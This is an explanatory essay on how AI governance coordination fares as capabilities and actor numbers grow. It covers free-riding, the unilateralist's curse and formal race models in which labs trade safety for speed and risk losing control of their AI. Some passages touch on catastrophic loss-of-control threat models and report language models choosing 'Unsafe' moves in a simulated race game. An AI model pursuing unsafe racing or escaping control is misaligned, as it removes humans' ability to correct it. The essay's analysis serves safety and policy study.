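# How the effectiveness of AI governance coordination changes as capabilities and the number of actors grow

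## Coordination measures, and why numbers and capabilities matter to them

AI governance consists of laws, company policies and international agreements meant to steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. Some of these work in one country regardless of what others do, such as a government's ban on its own police using face recognition. A coordination measure is a rule, promise or agreement whose effect depends on several developers or states acting together. Examples include a pledge among AI companies to test models before release, export controls shared by several chip-making countries, and a hypothetical treaty capping the size of training runs. For a given measure, an actor is a company, state or group able to build, run or supply advanced AI in a way relevant to that measure.

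AI systems are growing more capable, and more companies and countries can build them. Both trends often make coordination harder, but how much harder depends on the kind of measure, and in some cases they make it easier.

### What makes a measure effective

A measure is effective to the extent that it reduces risk, or gains time, compared with what would have happened without it. Compliance is a poor substitute for this test. Companies that promise to do what they had already planned will comply fully without changing anything, while a chip embargo that smugglers partly evade may still delay a rival by a year. The economist Scott Barrett, in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), makes this point with the Kyoto Protocol. The climate treaty succeeded in entering into force, but without the United States it could not materially lower the concentration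 of greenhouse gases. Barrett also considers a measure unsuccessful if it costs the world more than it is worth, even if everyone obeys it.

Time gained also needs careful interpretation. If a company withholds a model that can find software flaws at scale, and a rival publishes an equally able one eight months later, the withholding gained eight months. That delay helps a great deal if defenders spend it patching flaws, and very little if they don't. The time gained also depends on how quickly rivals catch up, so the same promise, kept equally well, might gain eight months one year and two months the next.

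### Three ways to count actors

People who say that "more actors" make governance harder may mean any of three numbers. One is the number of frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the day. Another is the number of actors able to run a dangerous model, which can be far larger. When a developer releases an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, this number grows to include everyone with enough hardware to run it, while the number able to train such a model from scratch stays the same.

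The remaining number is how many parties must consent to a rule. It can be very small. A national law binds every developer within its reach without other states' agreement, and a deal between two governments might cover most of the frontier. But even two parties can deadlock. The think tank Chatham House argues that the United States sees no reason to constrain its industry by treaty when it could regulate at home, and that China cannot accept verification (checking by outsiders that an actor is doing what it promised) if it gives third parties access to confidential model weights. Companies complicate the count further. According to a Just Security essay written while the EU's AI Act was still a draft, international organisations give private firms little room to participate directly, although those firms dominate the technology.

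### Free-riding and the size of the group

Safety from AI disasters is largely a public good, because one country's benefit from it leaves no less for others, and nobody can exclude those who don't pay for it. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting incentive to free-ride. A company pays the full cost of its safety work but captures only part of the benefit, so it does better to rely on safety that others pay for.

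The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of this. Two companies, A and B, can each hold back a model for thorough testing or rush it out. The payoffs below are illustrative, with A's listed first, and higher is better.

| | B holds back | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A rushes | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B waits, A gets 4 by rushing and 3 by waiting. If B rushes, A gets 2 by rushing and 1 by waiting. Rushing is better for A either way, and the same reasoning applies to B, so both rush and get 2 each when they could have had 3 each by waiting.

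Two companies that deal with each other repeatedly may manage to cooperate, since each can retaliate if the other breaks a promise. Larger groups find this harder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* quotes David Hume, who argued that two neighbours can agree to drain a shared meadow because each sees that his own failure ends the project, but a thousand cannot because each looks for a pretext to leave the work to the rest. Retaliation is also less effective in a large group. If most members keep an agreement and a few break it, those who keep it can punish the others only by giving up the benefits they are producing for themselves. Barrett concludes that threats severe enough to deter become less credible as more countries join, which limits how large a stable treaty can grow.

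The temptation to defect can rise with the number of actors. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, restates a result from the game theorist Thomas Schelling's line of work, in which the private gain from defecting and the total harm it causes are both fixed. Suppose that breaking an agreement gains the breaker 2 and does 10 of harm, spread evenly across all actors, including the breaker. With two actors, the breaker gains 2 and suffers 5, so nobody is tempted. With five, the gain and the loss cancel. With ten, the breaker comes out 1 ahead, and with twenty, 1.5 ahead, though the total harm is still five times the gain. The result depends on the gain staying fixed, but more competitors may also shrink the prize each can expect, a question studied in formal race models.

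The economist Mancur Olson built a general theory on this logic in 1965. If a public good is worth V to a group of n equal members and costs C, a member will pay for it alone only when V/n is greater than C, which becomes less likely as n grows. Unequal groups do better because one member may gain enough to provide some of the good alone. Olson called a group with at least one such member privileged. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers might provide AI safety in this way, by setting and enforcing standards for their own benefit that also protect everyone else, but they warn that uncoordinated moves by great powers could also contribute to a race.

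Oliver and Marwell (1988), in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, showed that Olson's conclusion that large groups fail holds clearly only when the cost of the good rises in proportion to the number who share it. When the cost is the same however many people use the good, as with a bridge, a larger group is more likely to include someone willing to pay for it. If one person in a hundred is both able and willing, a group of 10 has about a 10 percent chance of including such a person, a group of 100 has about a 60 percent chance, and a group of 1,000 is almost certain to include one. The cost of published safety research also depends little on how many people use it, so a growing field could well produce more of it.

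### Weakest-link, additive and best-shot goods

The effect of an additional actor on a measure depends on how individual efforts combine. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes two alternatives to the usual assumption that contributions add up. Under the weakest-link rule, the group gets only as much as its smallest contributor provides, while under the best-shot rule it gets what the largest contributor provides. Barrett applies these distinctions to states, classing disease eradication as a weakest-link good, cutting greenhouse gases as an additive one, and inventing a vaccine as a best-shot one.

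All three types occur in AI governance. Keeping a dangerous model out of general circulation is a weakest-link measure. It fails if any relevant actor does not comply, because one published copy is enough for everyone who wants to misuse it. Screening out small-time fraud is roughly additive, since each provider that refuses fraudsters reduces the total. A reliable method for detecting deception in models would be a best-shot good. Suppose ten actors each make a full effort, counted as 1, and an eleventh arrives and does nothing.

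| Kind of good | AI example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link (minimum) | Keeping a dangerous model out of circulation | 1 | 0 |
| Additive (average over actors) | Screening out small-time fraud | 1 | 0.91 |
| Best-shot (maximum) | Finding and publishing a safety method | 1 | 1 |

The newcomer defeats the first measure, slightly weakens the second and does not affect the third. The middle row is optimistic, because fraudsters whom ten providers turn away can move to the eleventh, much as Barrett points out that dirty industry tends to move to other countries when some cut pollution. If all the fraudsters move, the additive measure becomes a weakest-link one. The last row is optimistic too, because some safety advances also advance capabilities, as Blomquist and colleagues note, and publishing them may make the newcomer more capable.

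Weakest-link goods are fragile, but Hirshleifer found that voluntary contributors undersupply them less than other goods. As in Hume's meadow, nobody can rely on the others to do the work when any one failure ruins the project. In Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, laboratory subjects behaved as the theory predicts, free-riding least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule. This is encouraging for measures that all participants want to succeed, but it doesn't help when an actor doesn't share the goal or lacks the resources to do its part.

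Smallpox eradication nearly failed, in part because some poor countries lacked the means to finish the job, even though by Barrett's figures it needed about $100 million in outside help and saved the world about $1.35 billion a year. Coordination is harder still when actors don't know how much effort is needed. In *One bad apple spoils the barrel* (Carlsson, Ek and Lange, 2024), subjects contributed towards a threshold whose location they did not know. This uncertainty hurt weakest-link groups most, because nobody could make up for one low contributor. Actors in AI are in a similar position, since no one knows exactly how much restraint is enough.

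### The arithmetic of more parties

Among n actors there are n(n−1)/2 pairs, and a dispute within any pair can hold up a deal. If each actor complies with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that all of them comply is pⁿ.

| Actors | Pairs | All comply, p = 0.95 | All comply, p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 45 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
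| 20 | 190 | 0.36 | 0.82 |

The number of pairs of actors overstates how much bargaining is needed, because negotiators can propose a single text to everyone. The compliance figures matter most for weakest-link measures. If twenty actors each have a 0.95 probability of complying, an additive measure still gets 95 percent of the promised effort on average.

Assuming independence is unrealistic, because actors watch each other, answer to the same governments and react to the same news. After the United States declined to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, Australia declined too and Canada hesitated. When compliance is correlated like this, multiplying the individual probabilities understates the chance that everyone complies. In the extreme case, where all twenty comply or none do, that chance is 0.95 rather than 0.36. But failures then cluster, so a measure that would have lost one member loses most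 of them. Multiplying can also overstate the chance that everyone complies, if some actors find cheating more profitable because the rest are holding back.

Assuming 0.95 for every actor probably overstates compliance by newcomers, who did not write the rules and may have the most to gain by breaking them. If one of the twenty actors complies only half the time, the chance that all twenty comply falls from 0.36 to 0.19. The chance of full compliance also shrinks over time. If 0.95 is a yearly figure, five independent actors have only a 28 percent chance of going five years without a breach.

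### The unilateralist's curse

All of this can happen even when every actor means well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers actors who all want what is best for everyone and differ only in their judgement of an act that any of them could carry out alone. Publishing the weights of a powerful model is such an act. Suppose its true value is −1, a net harm, and each actor estimates that value with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation 1. An actor publishes if its own estimate is positive, which happens about 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one of N actors publishes is then 1 − 0.84^N, or about 50 percent with four actors, 82 percent with ten and 97 percent with twenty. Whether the weights are published depends on the most optimistic estimate, which tends to lie further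 above the truth as the number of actors grows.

The historical cases in "The Unilateralist's Curse" include Thomas Austin, who released rabbits in Australia in 1859 when many others could have done so but had not. The reverse problem occurs when any one party can block a good initiative, as when a treaty needs every signatory to ratify it.

The unilateralist's curse is not inevitable. Bostrom and colleagues show that a rational actor can correct for it without talking to anyone, by asking what the act is worth given that everyone else has judged it harmful. In one version of their model, a lone actor should go ahead if its estimate of the act's value is positive, but an actor in a group of four should do so only if its estimate is above 1. The LessWrong post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* goes further and argues that it is a mistake to treat the curse as a flaw in agents as such.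 That is right in theory, but in practice the correction requires an actor to know roughly how many others could do the same thing, and a company deciding whether to publish often does not know this.

Who holds the power to act matters as much as the number of actors. If release required the agreement of all four actors in the example, the chance of a harmful release would fall from about 50 percent to less than 0.1 percent. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) similarly proposes involving several groups in the governance of a single powerful system and authorising each of them to begin a shutdown, but cautions that adding groups does not automatically improve safety.

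### How growing capability changes a measure

The payoff table above shows two of the routes by which more capable AI can change a measure's effect. A larger prize increases the temptation to defect. If the reward for rushing alone rises from 4 to 6, that temptation triples, from 1 to 3. A larger shared danger reduces the temptation. If the prize stays at its original level but both companies lose 2 whenever anyone rushes, rushing alone pays 2 and holding back together pays 3, so a company that trusts its rival to wait will wait too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and the remaining problem is trust. If the prize and the danger both grow by 2, the original temptation returns.

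Danger has this effect only if the actors believe in it, and they have tended to believe in it late. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) finds that lasting regimes seldom come from foresight. Chernobyl led to agreement on nuclear safety norms, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to the Basel III rules for banks. The paper also argues that governance created in a crisis works best when institutions and monitoring already exist.

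Another route is cheaper imitation, which adds actors. Once a capability exists, others can reach it for less money, for instance through distillation, which means training their own models on a stronger model's answers. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reports that Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges.

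Finally, faster progress makes AI harder to regulate. The Just Security essay cites David Collingridge's dilemma, which is that a technology is easy to control while it is new, but nobody yet knows what to control, and by the time the harms are clear, control has become expensive and slow. Rapid progress leaves regulators less time to act between those two stages.

### The frontier developers in December 2026

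The strongest publicly available models come from three US companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese developers are behind them, including Moonshot (Kimi K3), DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen) and Z.ai (GLM). According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* page, the best open-weight model on its index of cyber capabilities in October 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the closed models' scores from six to seven months earlier. The revenue gap is wider. The six Chinese AI firms that Epoch AI counts as leading together earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

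A rule covering only the most advanced developers would therefore have to bind three companies under one government. Extending it to developers half a year behind would add several more under a second government. Where those developers publish their models' weights, nobody can count the actors able to run the models.

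## What race models say about more competitors and higher stakes

A race model is a mathematical game in which competitors can give up safety for a better chance of being first. The prisoner's dilemma between two companies is a very small example. Larger models let each competitor choose how much safety to give up. Researchers can then add rivals, enlarge the prize or worsen the danger, and work out how everyone's choices change. In most of these models, adding competitors makes a disaster more likely. Higher stakes can make one more or less likely, as in the two-company game, depending on how much the prize and the shared danger each grow.

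### Why more teams mean thinner leads

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the model that much of the later work builds on. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity and ranges from 0 (the team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

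Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ, and that the leader picks safety s. To overtake, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. It would then win an AI that works with a probability of about s − Δ, so overtaking is worth s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). Overtaking doesn't pay as long as

s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

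The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it sets its safety level s to Δ/e, capped at 1. At e = 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2 and accepts an 80 percent risk of disaster. The runner-up takes no precautions and still narrowly loses.

The number of teams affects risk because adding teams shrinks the average lead. If the teams' n capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1, they divide that interval into n + 1 gaps, counting the ones at either end, and each gap has an average length of 1/(n+1). The leader's advantage over the runner-up is one of these gaps. At e = 1 the leader's safety equals its lead, so the expected risk of disaster is 1 − 1/(n+1), or n/(n+1). This is 67 percent with two teams, 83 percent with five and 91 percent with ten.

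These figures agree with the general formula in "Racing to the Precipice", in which capabilities range from 0 to µ. As long as µ is no larger than e, the risk is 1 − µ/(e(n+1)). A large µ describes a technology in which skill counts for much more than corner-cutting, since even a team that drops every precaution gains only 1 point of score. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know nobody's, including their own. Their formulas give these risks of disaster:

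| Setting | What teams know | 2 teams | 5 teams | 10 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill matters little, full enmity (µ = 1, e = 1) | Nothing | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| | Own capability | 67% | 83% | 91% |
| | Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 91% |
| Skill matters a lot, half enmity (µ = 6, e = 0.5) | Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | Own capability | 2.1% | 0.5% | 3.8% |
| | Everyone's capability | 8% | 19% | 33% |

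The fifth row shows an exception. When skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own skill, going from two teams to five lowers the risk, because only weak teams take chances and a weak team seldom wins against four others. But a team of capability x sets its safety at x/(e(n−1)+1), so each team also takes fewer precautions as n grows, and by ten teams this has outweighed the benefit. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that splitting teams up would help only in very specific situations, and that it is better to encourage groups to merge.

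Reducing enmity between teams can lower risk as much as reducing the number of teams. With µ = 1 and public capabilities, halving enmity (e) from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk with two teams from 67 to 42 percent. Five teams with e = 0.5 face the same 67 percent risk as two teams with e = 1.

### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues drew a further conclusion that surprised them, which is that information makes races more dangerous. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, showed that this is only sometimes true. The earlier model leaves no room for luck, because the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues study two states and let the weaker one win occasionally. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, state i beats state j with probability

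1 / (1 + exp(−m(kᵢ − kⱼ))).

They call m decisiveness. A performance lead of 0.2 wins 60 percent of the time at m = 2 and 98 percent at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the model becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues.

Learning a rival's capability has two opposite effects here. States that learn they are far apart take more care, because the laggard is unlikely to win and the leader is unlikely to be overtaken. States that learn they are level cut their precautions sharply. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that which effect is larger depends on m. In the case they plot, with capabilities ranging up to 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information is safer until m reaches 6 and riskier after that. States that don't know even their own capability always do at least as well as states that know only their own.

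The historical cases fit the theory, but they were chosen to illustrate it, which makes them weaker evidence than a test. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile force, and the US Air Force expected it to have hundreds of missiles by 1959. The United States armed as though it were far behind. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had 4 missiles to its own 40. Sputnik, by contrast, publicly showed that the two countries were close, and it set off the space race.

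The model can also represent rising capability through decisiveness, because research becomes more predictable as the goal gets closer. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the US government could forecast the remaining work accurately, and it spent heavily to finish faster. If AI development follows the same course, late stages will be more dangerous than early ones, and disclosing capabilities to rivals could go from easing a race to intensifying it.

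Emery-Xu and colleagues then drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. The race becomes more dangerous as the loser's conduct affects the risk more, because each state's own precautions then protect it less. Several AI companies running risky systems at the same time are closer to this version than to the original.

### Adding labs to a calibrated model

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assumes that a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them. The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins with an AI able to automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab devotes a constant share of its compute to capability research and a fixed 5 percent to safety research. The rest serves customers, whose payments the model leaves out. The risk of catastrophe rises with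 capability and the speed of advance, and falls as safety knowledge builds up. If no catastrophe happens, one lab wins a commercial prize, and each lab's odds of winning are better the earlier it finishes.

Gan takes the central numbers from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that example, three labs at full speed get through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. Gan then sets the reward for speed so that racing labs choose to spend half their compute on research. With that reward, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.

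A lab in this model keeps slowing down until another month of delay no longer reduces the danger by enough to be worth it. Gan calls the required reduction a hurdle. For labs under a common rule it is just the monthly discount rate r, here 0.25 percent. For one of N racing labs it is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where κ measures how strongly the contest rewards an early finish and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. The term Nr is larger than r because a lab counts only one Nth of the danger it adds. The other term appears because a lab that waits hands its rivals better odds. With three labs, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the hurdle is about 8.3 percent a month, or 33 times the hurdle under a common rule.

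| Case | Compute spent on research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, prize independent of speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

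In these rows, Gan assumes that the industry's total danger at a given pace is the same however many labs there are, so the extra risk from a fourth lab comes entirely from incentives. Gan also computes a version in which each new lab adds its own danger. There the hurdle peaks at three labs and falls to about 8.0 percent with four and 7.5 percent with five, because a fixed prize split among more labs matters less to each one relative to its existing business. Each lab may therefore slow down, but total risk still rises in every case Gan computes, from one lab to five. For five labs to be no more dangerous than three, each would have to cut its own contribution by 40 percent, and the weaker incentive doesn't reduce it by nearly that much.

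Gan also estimates how much of the 69-point gap between racing and a common rule comes from the contest for the prize. The estimate depends on the order of the calculation. If the prize first stops depending on speed, the risk drops by 63 points, or 91 percent of the gap. If each lab first counts all the danger it creates, the risk falls to 33 percent, and the contest then accounts for only 39 percent of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65 percent. The contest and the labs' disregard for danger multiply each other's effects, since a lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger it adds behaves as if every gain from speed were three times as large. When Gan recalibrates to a 25 percent probability of catastrophe, the contest's average share falls to 44 percent.

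The contest has a large role in these results partly because Gan assumes that labs race at 50 percent and attributes to the contest whatever the other forces can't explain. The method also fails in some plausible worlds, because no reward for speed makes labs settle at 50 percent if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months or the full-speed probability of catastrophe is below about 12 percent.

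### Open publication and the White House accord

The most surprising of Gan's results is that complete openness would slow the labs to the pace a common rule would set, which is close to a halt. If every lab published each capability finding immediately, all of them would work from the same frontier, and speed would no longer improve a lab's odds of winning the prize. Each lab's research would also advance everyone's frontier, which would bring the prize closer for all of them and increase the danger they share. A lab would therefore weigh earlier arrival against added danger exactly as the industry as a whole would.

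Real publication is slower and less complete than the model assumes. A lab that releases its findings six months late has a six-month lead, and one that keeps its best idea secret has a lead that nobody else can see. Foreign rivals can also read what domestic labs publish, as Gan notes. The model's catastrophes come from labs losing control of their own systems, so it leaves out the harm that criminals could do with a published AI model. The result is a reason to think that secrecy intensifies a race, but it is far from enough to justify publishing dangerous AI models.

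Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, in which six AI and chip companies accepted safety controls and audits but no limit on speed. In the model, the accord would not slow the race, because each lab would gain as much from speeding up as before. But if audits led every lab to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the risk would still fall from 75 to 54 percent, even though the labs would respond by raising research from 50 to 75 percent of compute. Adding a common rule on pace to the same safety effort would cut the risk to 4 percent. Gan doesn't model how well the audits would work.

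If only one of the three labs slowed to the pace the common rule sets, its rivals would cut research from 50 to 35 percent and the risk would fall to 57 percent. That reduction in risk is 27 percent of what the same restraint would achieve if it bound all three.

### When danger favours stopping

The model of Armstrong and colleagues can be used to argue that fear slows a race, although they don't present it that way. Suppose each team values victory at 1, defeat at 0 and disaster at −9. Adding 9 to each value and dividing by 10 doesn't change any team's decisions, and it puts the values on the original model's scale, where they correspond to an enmity of 0.1. With µ = 1 and public capabilities, the risk of disaster is then 10 percent for two teams, 22 percent for five and 38 percent for ten. These risks are lower than the 67, 83 and 91 percent found when disaster is no worse than defeat,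 but they still rise with the number of teams.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that sufficient danger would make a moratorium on superintelligence serve each state's own interest. Their target is the common objection that any state that pauses simply loses to one that doesn't. They model two states, each of which either pauses or races. If a racing state wins, it loses control of its AI with probability 15 percent. A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat 1 − W, and a loss of control costs both states C. Let P be a state's chance of winning if both states act alike, and let B measure how much racing improves its odds against a state that pauses. With s = 0.85 as the safety of a racing state, it prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival when

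C ≥ (W/(1−s)) × (1 − exp(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1,

and prefers to pause even against a racing rival when

C ≥ (sW/(1−s)) × (exp(B) − 1) × (1 − P) − 1.

For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, with B = 1.5 as in one of their main cases, the formulas give three zones.

| Cost of losing control, where a safe victory is worth 1 | A state's best choice |
|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Race, whatever the other does |
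| 1.6 to 8.9 | Do the same as the other |
| Above 8.9 | Pause, whatever the other does |

The middle zone is a stag hunt, so a joint pause there depends on the competitors trusting each other to pause. If the winner's advantage W falls from 1 to 0.7, the zone's boundaries drop to 0.8 and 5.9, so anything that makes losing less bad also makes a pause easier to reach.

A wide gap between the states creates a different problem. A leader that would win 95 percent of the time is willing to pause at any positive C. The laggard, which would almost certainly lose a safe contest, prefers to gamble until C passes 3.9. Roussel and colleagues call this situation Subversion. It is a problem for proposals in which the leading country slows down first, because the leader's caution gives the laggard a chance to overtake it.

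Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a similar division in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, which models two companies that can change speed at any moment. A safety threshold, the level of capability the world can handle, rises at a steady rate g, more slowly than a company's capability rises at full speed. There is no danger while the leading company stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that would end both companies' profits may strike at any time. A company's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

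If both companies race, their profits grow at α − β. If both keep to the threshold, profits grow at g(α − β). Racing therefore brings extra growth of (1 − g)(α − β), but it also brings a chance of disaster, λ, per unit of time. That extra growth is the lower boundary for λ. Below it, both companies prefer to race, and joint restraint can't last. The upper boundary is (1 − g)α. Above it, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so all-out racing can't last. Between the boundaries, either racing or restraint can last, because each company does best by matching what it expects the other to do. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If safety advances faster, at g = 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2.

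Fudenberg and Koh also suppose that a company can hide new capabilities for some time before deploying them, so a company that breaks an agreement builds up a lead before its rival notices. Below the lower boundary, restraint fails even without a delay, and above the upper one, it can survive any delay. In between, it survives only if the delay is short enough. With the first set of numbers above, a discount rate of 3 and a constant λ, the longest delay it can survive under their formula is 0.09 units of time when λ is 0.6 and 0.61 units when λ is 0.9. One unit is the time a company at full speed takes to gain one unit of capability. An agreement can thus survive a longer delay when the danger is greater. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who work inside companies, such as the research organisation METR, could shorten the delay.

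This seems to conflict with the finding that knowing a rival's capability can make a race more dangerous. The results differ because they depend on whether competitors can respond to each other's choices. In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and Emery-Xu and colleagues, each competitor chooses its level of safety once, so it can use information only to decide how hard to race. Companies that adjust continually can also use information to detect cheating and retaliate, and the prospect of retaliation supports restraint.

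Danger is a reason to slow down only if waiting makes the technology safer. In Gan's model, cutting the productivity of safety research by a quarter raises the full-speed risk from 75 to 86 percent. The racing labs respond by speeding up, to 95 percent of compute, because they now learn less from a month of delay. With no safety learning, neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would slow down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, slower safety progress likewise widens the range of conditions in which companies race. The prospects for voluntary restraint are therefore poor when capabilities grow frightening while safety research stalls.

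### Everyone has to believe in the same danger

All of these models assume that the competitors agree about the danger. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the teams agree on what a given level of precaution achieves. Gan's labs share one estimate of how risk changes with speed, and Fudenberg and Koh's companies both know λ and can see where the safety threshold lies. Roussel and colleagues treat C as an objective fact and suggest differing beliefs as a topic for future work.

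Disagreement between competitors can badly undermine restraint. Suppose one of Roussel and colleagues' evenly matched states puts the harm from losing control at 10 and the other puts it at 1. By their formulas, the worried state pauses and the unworried one races, whatever the other does. The unworried state then wins 82 percent of the time, and the probability of catastrophe is about 12 percent, only slightly below the 15 percent if both states raced. In Fudenberg and Koh's example with boundaries at 0.5 and 1, joint restraint ends if one company puts λ at 0.3, even if its rival correctly puts it at 0.9.

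Shared belief is therefore close to a weakest-link good, limited by the least convinced company. It is harder to maintain among more companies, though less so than if they formed their views independently. The two-player models that favour restraint omit this difficulty, and Roussel and colleagues themselves expect more players to shrink the zones in which a moratorium is rational.

They also argue that belief in the danger is spreading. They cite the 2023 statement on extinction risk signed by the heads of leading AI companies, that year's Bletchley Declaration by 28 countries, and a poll in which 61 percent of Americans said AI threatens humanity's future. In their model, though, two equal rivals would consider a joint pause only if they accepted a 15 percent chance of losing control and rated that outcome as more than 1.6 times as bad as victory would be good. The examples are good evidence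 of growing concern, but much weaker evidence that any government holds those views.

### Races in the laboratory

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of people recruited online played a race game developed from earlier theoretical work by Han and colleagues. Each player acted as a company and chose Safe or Unsafe in every round. Safe moved them forward one step, and Unsafe moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more immediately, with 2.4 points against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. After the fifth round, the game had a 20 percent chance of ending each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, but only the winner risked a setback that would wipe out all their earnings. The probability of a setback was the share of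 rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

The 338 people whose choices the researchers analysed did not play more safely under a 90 percent maximum than under a 60 percent maximum, contrary to the prediction the researchers made before collecting data. The players' appetite for risk, measured beforehand by a choice between gambles, did not predict how they played either.

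The rival's last move predicted much more. In the fullest analysis, when the race was level and a player had just played Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 80 percent higher if the rival had just played Unsafe. When both players had just played Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered the odds by about a quarter, but that result is fragile and loses statistical significance when the analysis ignores first-round choices. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns by exploring the data after their predictions had failed, so the patterns need to be confirmed in a new experiment.

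In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to language models. They also report predictions from an evolutionary model of the game, in which successful strategies spread through a population. At its main settings, the model predicts that Unsafe play will drop from 98 to 2 percent as the maximum risk rises from 60 to 90 percent. People showed no such drop, which is a reason not to read sharp thresholds like those of Roussel and colleagues as forecasts of behaviour.

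The language models differed widely in how often they played Unsafe. Over the first five rounds, the rate was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 73 to 83 percent for three Gemini models, compared with 56 percent for people. Each model's behaviour also stayed within a narrow range, while people varied widely.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five companies, under a rule from Han and colleagues. In each round, the companies split 4 points in proportion to their speed, and each Safe company loses 1 point for its precautions. If everyone plays Safe, each company gains 1 point a round with two companies, 0.33 with three and nothing with four, and loses 0.2 with five. Adding competitors therefore shrinks each company's share until it no longer exceeds the points lost to precautions, even if nobody cuts corners. The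 other models lack this mechanism.

The models did not play Unsafe steadily more often as the number of players grew. Across 180 races and 6,120 decisions, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time with three, four and five players, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84, 87 and 84 percent. Pham and colleagues do not attribute these differences to group size, because the payoffs and prompt length also changed with the number of players, and they ran no matching two-player condition.

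It is also doubtful that the models were following the game. In a comprehension test, another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules, but only 22 percent of those about updating the state of the race and 17 percent of those about expected payoffs. Telling a model to act as a risk-seeking executive instead of a risk-averse one raised its Unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points. The results mostly measure how models respond to a prompt and provide almost no evidence about how companies behave.

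### How far the models fit real companies

In the public-information version of Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the best two teams affect the risk. Adding teams matters because it makes a close second more likely, but this assumes that newcomers are as good, on average, as existing teams. Newcomers to frontier AI often aren't. A developer that starts a year behind and stays there doesn't change the leader's margin, while that margin could disappear without any new entrants if the second-place developer caught up. For this kind of risk, the distance between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google is a better indicator than the number of companies training large models.

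That changes if laggards can cause a catastrophe too. In Gan's version with separate dangers, every lab that gets through the takeoff period adds risk, whether or not it wins. However, all labs in the model have the same compute and technology, so it can't show how much risk a weaker lab adds. That probably depends on the danger. At first, only the leading labs risk losing control of a highly capable system, but the followers face the same risk when they reach that capability a few months later.

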